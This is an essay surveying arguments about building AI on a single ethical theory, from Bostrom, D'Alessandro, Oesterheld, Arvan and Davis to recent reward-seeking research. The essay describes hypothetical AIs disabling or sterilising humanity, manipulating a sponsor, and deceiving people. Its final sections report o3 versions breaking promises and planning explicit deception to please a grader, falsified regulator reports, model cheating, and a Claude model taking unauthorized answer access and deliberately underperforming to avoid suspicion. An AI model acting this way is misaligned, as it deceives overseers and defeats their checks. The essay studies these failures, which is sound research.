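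D'Alessandro then applies this principle to having children. Anyone who creates a person helps cause all the pains and pleasures of that person's life. A good life might contain 100 units of pleasure and 40 units of pain. If harms count five times as much as benefits, the pain counts as 200 and outweighs the pleasure, so creating this person would be wrong. The view that having children is wrong is called anti-natalism. Its best-known defender, David Benatar, argues that most lives are very bad, but D'Alessandro's version works even if most lives are good.

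The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill drew an even stranger conclusion from similar premises, that we should do as little as possible if causing harm is much worse than allowing it. Almost anything a person does, such as holding up traffic for a minute, slightly changes when other people conceive children, and so changes which people will exist. Anyone who acts therefore helps cause every harm in those lives, while someone who does nothing merely allows harm. Mogensen and MacAskill meant this as a challenge to deontologists. D'Alessandro believes deontologists have a good answer, which is that the stricter standard for causing harm does not apply to behavior that leaves everyone's risk of harm unchanged.

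An anti-natalist AI might only refuse to help people have children, because most deontologists think each agent must avoid doing wrong but need not stop others from doing it. However, D'Alessandro describes two ways such an AI could become dangerous.

- It might try to prevent its own future wrongs. If it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies and create 10²³ new lives, it could avoid taking part by disabling the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now. Some deontologists accept this kind of trade, in which an agent does a smaller wrong now to avoid doing a greater one later. A more scrupulous AI might consider painless mass sterilization instead.
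- It might also prefer a world in which other people do less wrong, and try to persuade them to stop having children. An AI with superhuman powers of persuasion might need to convince only a few leaders.

Other kinds of deontology have similar problems. Contractualists judge acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and many hold that it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent. Nobody can consent to being born, and people who never exist have no complaint. The philosopher John Taurek denied that the number of victims matters morally, so in his view a million deaths are no worse than one. Some who share this view would use a lottery weighted by the numbers to decide whether to save a few people or many. If the choice were between human extinction and the loss of half of humanity, extinction would have a one in three chance.

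The obvious repair, an absolute ban on causing serious harm, would leave the AI unable to act, because nearly every action has some tiny chance of causing such harm. A ban on actions above a certain level of risk avoids this, but gives the AI no way to choose when every option is above that level. Another repair is to weaken the asymmetry. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, the pain in the example would count as 80, and creating the person would be permissible. But the closer the weights are to equal, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

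D'Alessandro's scenarios would occur only if an AI adopted a version of deontology with these implications, drew a conclusion that most deontologists reject, and then acted on it against everyone's wishes. A person who found that a favorite theory permitted extinction would probably take this as evidence against the theory, and an AI could in principle do the same. But it would then rely on something besides the theory, such as common sense or doubt, which the proposal leaves out.

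### How much depends on vast power and unlimited goals?

In another essay for the IEET, Danaher lists the premises of Muehlhauser and Helm's wider argument, one of which is that the AI would be vastly more powerful than we are. Muehlhauser and Helm also discuss only a single AI, for simplicity, and assume that it has a utility function over states of the world. Bostrom agrees that power is essential, because a weak agent is easy to control and can do little damage, and strong rivals may already have taken the resources an agent would need.

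Gaining power can change an AI's behavior even when its goal stays the same. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this best by answering questions well, being charming and earning money, but once it is strong enough, it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The example partly answers the suggestion, which Danaher takes from the writer Alexander Kruel, that developers would stop working on an AI that did strange things. The AI might not do anything strange until it was too late to stop it. This answer is weaker if AI systems gain power gradually, because the sponsor would probably notice some flattery or manipulation before the AI could implant electrodes.

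The disasters also depend on a goal that the AI can always achieve more fully, but Bostrom argues that a limited goal could be dangerous too. He imagines an AI that has to make a million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. If it is 99.9999% sure, further checking can still raise its chance of success by up to 0.0001 percentage points, so it keeps gathering resources to check. Its makers could tell it to stop once it is 95% sure of success, but Bostrom replies that it might still reach 95% by some extravagant method. In another essay for the IEET, Danaher cannot decide how seriously to take such possibilities.

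Bostrom's argument shows that a limited goal doesn't guarantee safety, but it leaves out any penalty for acting. If the AI loses even a little utility for each unit of energy it uses, at some point another check is no longer worth the energy. *Superintelligence 12* lists other goals that make huge projects less attractive, including goals with short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill. A commenter there adds that sensible minds balance many goals and settle for good enough, as people do. Another replies that human minds are messy because they evolved, and that designers could still give an AI a single utility function.

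These limits are less useful for an AI programmed with an ethical theory than for one running a paperclip factory. A factory owner loses nothing by asking for a million paperclips and no more. Standard utilitarianism has no such stopping point, because more well-being is always better, wherever and whenever it occurs. A utilitarian AI that stopped at "enough" well-being or ignored everything after next year might be much safer, but it would no longer be following the theory.

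The most extreme scenarios don't apply to weaker systems. A medical adviser cannot convert the galaxy, and its makers can correct it after a mistake. D'Alessandro thinks that deontological rules might work well in a chatbot, for example to limit deception. But some failures don't require great power. A care robot whose goal is to see patients smile might learn to coax smiles from people who are miserable. A hospital system that followed simple act utilitarianism could conclude that it should kill one patient whose organs would save five others, and controlling that patient's medication would be enough to do it.

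## Can a theory be defined for a machine, and would the machine follow it?

In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a utility function that scores each possible world by the amount of happiness in it, but no programming language has a built-in term for happiness. A philosopher's definition, such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", only replaces one undefined word with several others. The programmer would have to keep defining terms until the definition used only things a computer can work with, ultimately mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers.

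Programming a theory also requires answers to hard questions that a philosopher could leave open. The code will implement some answer to Bostrom's question about copies of a happy brain state, whether or not the programmer has thought about it.

Goals outside ethics have the same difficulty. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximize paperclips" leaves a lot undefined, such as whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometers long, exists only in a computer simulation, or has no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. An AI that counted only paperclips with some chance of being useful would be much less dangerous, because it would have a reason to keep people and paper around.

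### A formal definition of one theory

Caspar Oesterheld has tried to give an ethical theory the precision that Bostrom asks for. His paper *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) defines the version of utilitarianism that counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. In a companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering, he says he sees no way to define pleasure for every possible kind of being without referring to preferences. He also rejects deontology, partly because it relies on a distinction between direct and indirect consequences that he thinks nobody can state precisely for a machine.

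Economists had already written utilitarianism as a formula, but their formulas start with a list of people and what each person wants. The physical world doesn't come with such a list. Oesterheld therefore works with a cellular automaton, a simple artificial universe made of cells, in which a fixed rule turns each state into the next. Any pattern of cells might be an agent, and the definition has to specify how to infer what it wants.

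He treats this as a guess from evidence. For a pattern s and a possible goal u, Bayes' theorem gives

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(u | s) is the probability that u is the pattern's goal. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to achieve u would have chosen this pattern. P(u) is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the pattern, and it is higher for simpler goals. Dividing by P(s) makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

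Suppose a pattern behaves like a thermostat, and its goal is either to keep a room warm or to increase disorder, with both equally likely in advance. A designer who wanted warmth might choose this pattern 1 time in 100. A designer who wanted disorder might choose it 1 time in 10,000, because almost any other pattern would increase disorder just as well. The probability that the goal is warmth is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001), or about 99%.

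The pattern's welfare is the sum, over all possible goals, of

P(u | s) × u(h)

where u(h) is how well the whole history of the universe scores on goal u. If the history scores 10 for warmth and 3 for disorder, the thermostat's welfare is about 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 3 = 9.93. Adding up the welfare of every pattern at every moment gives the total that a preference utilitarian should maximize.

So a moral theory can be written in mathematics, but no computer could run this one. The method Oesterheld suggests for measuring the simplicity of goals is incomputable, meaning no program can carry it out exactly. The sums can also be infinite or depend on the order of addition, and using the formula in the real world would require information about every particle.

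Other gaps would remain even with unlimited computing power. Somebody has to choose the probabilities, and P(s | u) depends on what counts as a rational choice, which philosophers dispute. Adding up different individuals' scores raises the same problem of scale as adding up the scores of different moral theories, a problem Oesterheld sets aside. He also warns that trivial patterns with trivial preferences might outweigh everything else, which is hard to check because nobody can do the calculation.

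His essay claims that preference utilitarianism has an important advantage, because if critics object that it would lead to an outcome nobody wants, its defenders can reply that the AI would then not bring that outcome about. But the formula adds up the preferences of every pattern that ever exists, so an AI could outweigh people's preferences by creating vast numbers of simple patterns that are easy to satisfy. Oesterheld (2018), in *Towards a formalization of Hedonic well-being in physicalist world models*, later tried to define happiness as believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. He concedes that this probably misses part of what people mean by happiness. The definition would also reward an AI for deceiving people into believing they had got what they wanted.

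### How should a machine interpret moral words?

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues that AI developers who settle on a moral principle still face a trilemma, a choice among three seriously flawed options.

- They can give every moral word a strict meaning. Suppose they interpret Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means as "never start using physical force against anyone". The machine then could not drag someone off an unsafe bridge if this might bruise them. The makers could add an exception for rescues, but people don't agree on a full list of exceptions.
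- They can let the machine choose among interpretations. People do this too, and they abuse it. Someone who watches an enemy drown might say, "I didn't kill him, I just didn't help." In the film *I, Robot*, a computer bound by Asimov's First Law decides to enslave humanity for its own protection.
- They can let the machine learn what moral words mean from human behavior. It may then learn our faults as well, as a Microsoft chatbot did when it picked up racist speech in less than a day.

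Arvan applies this to GenEth, a later program by Michael and Susan Anderson that learns principles from ethicists' judgments. GenEth matched the judgments of five ethicists 88% of the time on 24 multiple-choice questions. Arvan objects that the questions were easy (one was about a bale of hay in the road) and that the percentage doesn't measure how bad the errors are. A machine that agreed with us 99% of the time would still be unacceptable if it enslaved humanity the other 1%.

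The trilemma is less decisive for a machine that people can overrule. Judges also have to interpret broad words such as "reasonable", and the legal system works tolerably because other courts can overrule them. People could likewise correct a care robot's worst interpretations. That safeguard would be missing for a superintelligence that nobody could overrule. Arvan's own solution is to build machines that imagine possible pasts and futures from different points of view and try to stay within the interpretations that the moral community accepts. Such a machine would keep adjusting to a moral discussion that never ends, so it would not be following a finished theory.

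### Learning morality from cases

The chatbot learned from whatever its users typed, and a more careful method would be to choose the examples. MIRI's FAQ describes a version in which human judges rate thousands of actions, laws and character traits, and the machine looks for the principles behind the ratings. As with MEDETHEX, the judges would have to agree, or somebody would have to settle their disagreements.

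MIRI raises two further problems. Ratings of present-day cases may be a poor guide to a world that a superintelligence has transformed, and the machine may learn a pattern that fits the examples only by coincidence. The FAQ illustrates the second problem with a story about researchers who trained a program to find camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, and trained the program on half of each set. It sorted the other half perfectly but did badly on new photographs, because it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. All the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

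MIRI calls this a parable, and it is probably an urban legend, but real systems have made the same mistake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray, and a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. A program that learned morality from cases could similarly learn to approve of whatever its judges found familiar or well phrased.

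### Davis's reply to Bostrom

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, argues that Bostrom makes ethics look much harder than it is. Bostrom's point about memory registers reminds him of arguments from the 1960s that machines could never be intelligent because they only manipulate registers. Bostrom also compares the programmer's task to computer vision, which is very hard to program. Davis replies that vision is a central problem in AI, one that Bostrom's own scenario assumes researchers will have solved.

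Davis considers understanding human ethics one of the easier problems in AI. An AI would need this understanding anyway, for example to follow a story. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be a master manipulator, but an AI that seemed completely amoral would be bad at manipulating people. The dispute depends on Davis's next step. If the AI can understand human morality, he finds it hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality.

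Davis also offers a minimum standard. An AI's makers choose a group of admirable dead people whose biographies it has read, and instruct it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead so that the AI cannot change their opinions. Davis thinks this standard would be enough to stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving us, but he doesn't mean it as a guide to everyday decisions or a contribution to moral philosophy. He also thinks it is easy to explain and resembles one of the ways people acquire a moral sense.

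Bostrom would like a superintelligence to improve on our morality. Davis thinks this is unnecessary and dangerous, because the AI might conclude that it should replace us with a worthier species. He would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. But 1700 is a poor choice, since many respected people then accepted slavery, and an AI with their morality might well enslave some of us. Still, Davis's standard has an advantage over a complete ethical theory because it only has to rule out catastrophes, and admirable people agree about those much more than they agree about ethics as a whole.

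In the discussion of *Superintelligence 20*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter suggests that the AI could exploit a loophole by rewriting the biographies. Another answers that the AI's goal should refer to the people instead of the books about them, and sees no reason to think this is impossible. The first commenter also suspects that much of the difficulty is in defining "disapprove". Gandhi had no opinion on copying minds onto computers, so the AI would have to guess what he would have thought after someone explained it to him, and his answer might depend on how it was explained.

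### Understanding without caring

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, by Rob Bensinger, argues that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them.

Bensinger also explains why progress in vision need not bring progress in ethics. Researchers can easily check whether a program is getting better at recognizing objects, but they disagree about which moral answers are right. Poor vision also makes an AI less useful and less powerful, but bad values may not reduce its power at all.

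It is also hard to choose when to define the AI's goal. Suppose the makers want an AI to do what Gandhi would have wanted. If they write this goal before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "want" themselves and may get them wrong. If they wait and ask an intelligent AI for the definitions, they need to know it will answer honestly, so they must already have made it fairly trustworthy. Bostrom considers giving the AI temporary goals and replacing them once it has the right concepts, but by then it may be able to resist the change.

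Petersen defends a position between Davis's and Bensinger's. He agrees with Bostrom that nobody can write out a complex goal in advance, so the AI would have to learn it. But learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and that standard then seems to be the AI's real goal. Petersen's solution is for the AI to start with a vague goal and fill in the details so that its aims and beliefs are coherent, much as people do when they work out what they want from life.

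A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, because a plan fails if a later self abandons it. Software can copy and alter itself, so an AI would see no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. Petersen extends the same reasoning to the past. An AI that makes paperclips got its goal from designers who wanted to hold paper together, so it has to work out their goals to work out its own. The designers got their aims partly from other people, so the AI ends up trying to reconcile everybody's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

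He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical in this way. His argument has about six steps, and if they were independent, an average confidence of 82% in each would give roughly that figure. He makes an exception for the case where the makers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and shape. The AI would then have nothing to learn, and we would still be in serious trouble.

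The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from the AI's goal to its designers' goals. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. An AI could likewise know why its designers wanted paperclips without adopting their goals. The argument works better for an AI that is unsure of its goal and looks to people to settle it, but somebody would have to build it that way.

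### Do today's models understand ethics?

The programmers in this dispute write goals in code. Companies train today's leading models instead, first on huge amounts of text and then on examples and scores for good behavior. The models learned how people use the word "happiness", so nobody had to define it in terms of memory registers.

Two of these companies have published descriptions of the behavior they want, and neither tells its models to follow a single ethical theory. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry and to keep some uncertainty about which moral views are right. Anthropic gives more weight to good practical judgment than to theory, though it adds a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec is built mainly around a ranking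 of instructions, with OpenAI's rules above those of developers and users.

The evidence on understanding favors Davis. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested how people rate moral reasoning by AI models and by humans. In the first part, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the second part, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, written either by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, or by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

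An earlier blind test had a similar result. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in 2023, experienced professionals, including ethics professors and clergy, could not tell whether ChatGPT's advice was more or less useful than Appiah's. Randomly chosen participants preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time.

These studies measure how good the advice seems, and fluent writing may explain part of the result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such tests in Scientific American because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models preferred harm through inaction to harm through action more strongly than people did. Unlike people, the models were also biased toward one of the answers "yes" and "no", so rewording a question could change their advice. Maier, one of the researchers,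 warns that compelling advice is not necessarily sound.

But Davis claimed only that an AI could understand ethics as ordinary people do, and these models from 2023 and 2024 already came close to that. A model that can advise people on family quarrels can also recognize that they don't want it to paralyze their faces into smiles.

### Do they follow what they understand?

Companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its makers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the makers intend.

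Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished.

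Next, the researchers gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The copy then had to choose between keeping its promise and finishing the task. The researchers ran the task about 300 times for each copy and counted the broken promises.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
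|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader far more closely than the early one. The researchers saw the same pattern in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to regulators. They also tested four versions from the same run on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence grew over the run, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were simply more suggestible.

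In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late version recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasons that the grader will fail the work unless the tests pass, plans to make the promise and break it, and calls this explicit deception. This is very close to what Bensinger predicted, since the model could describe what its makers wanted but did something else.

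The result is limited because OpenAI had not given these versions safety training, and the trend was weaker in some of the programming tests. But Højmark and colleagues also cite misbehavior in more finished models. The testing organization METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would have looked suspicious.

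Davis's supporters can point to the 9% figure as evidence that training can change behavior a great deal, since the late version nearly always kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But a company could not rely on this behavior where the model thought nobody was grading it, or where it could fool the grader.

A company could try to train a model to follow utilitarianism by scoring each answer on how well it fits the theory. The model might learn to give perfect utilitarian answers. But a model that had adopted utilitarianism and one that pursued only high scores would both pass, and more training of the same kind would not show which one the company had.
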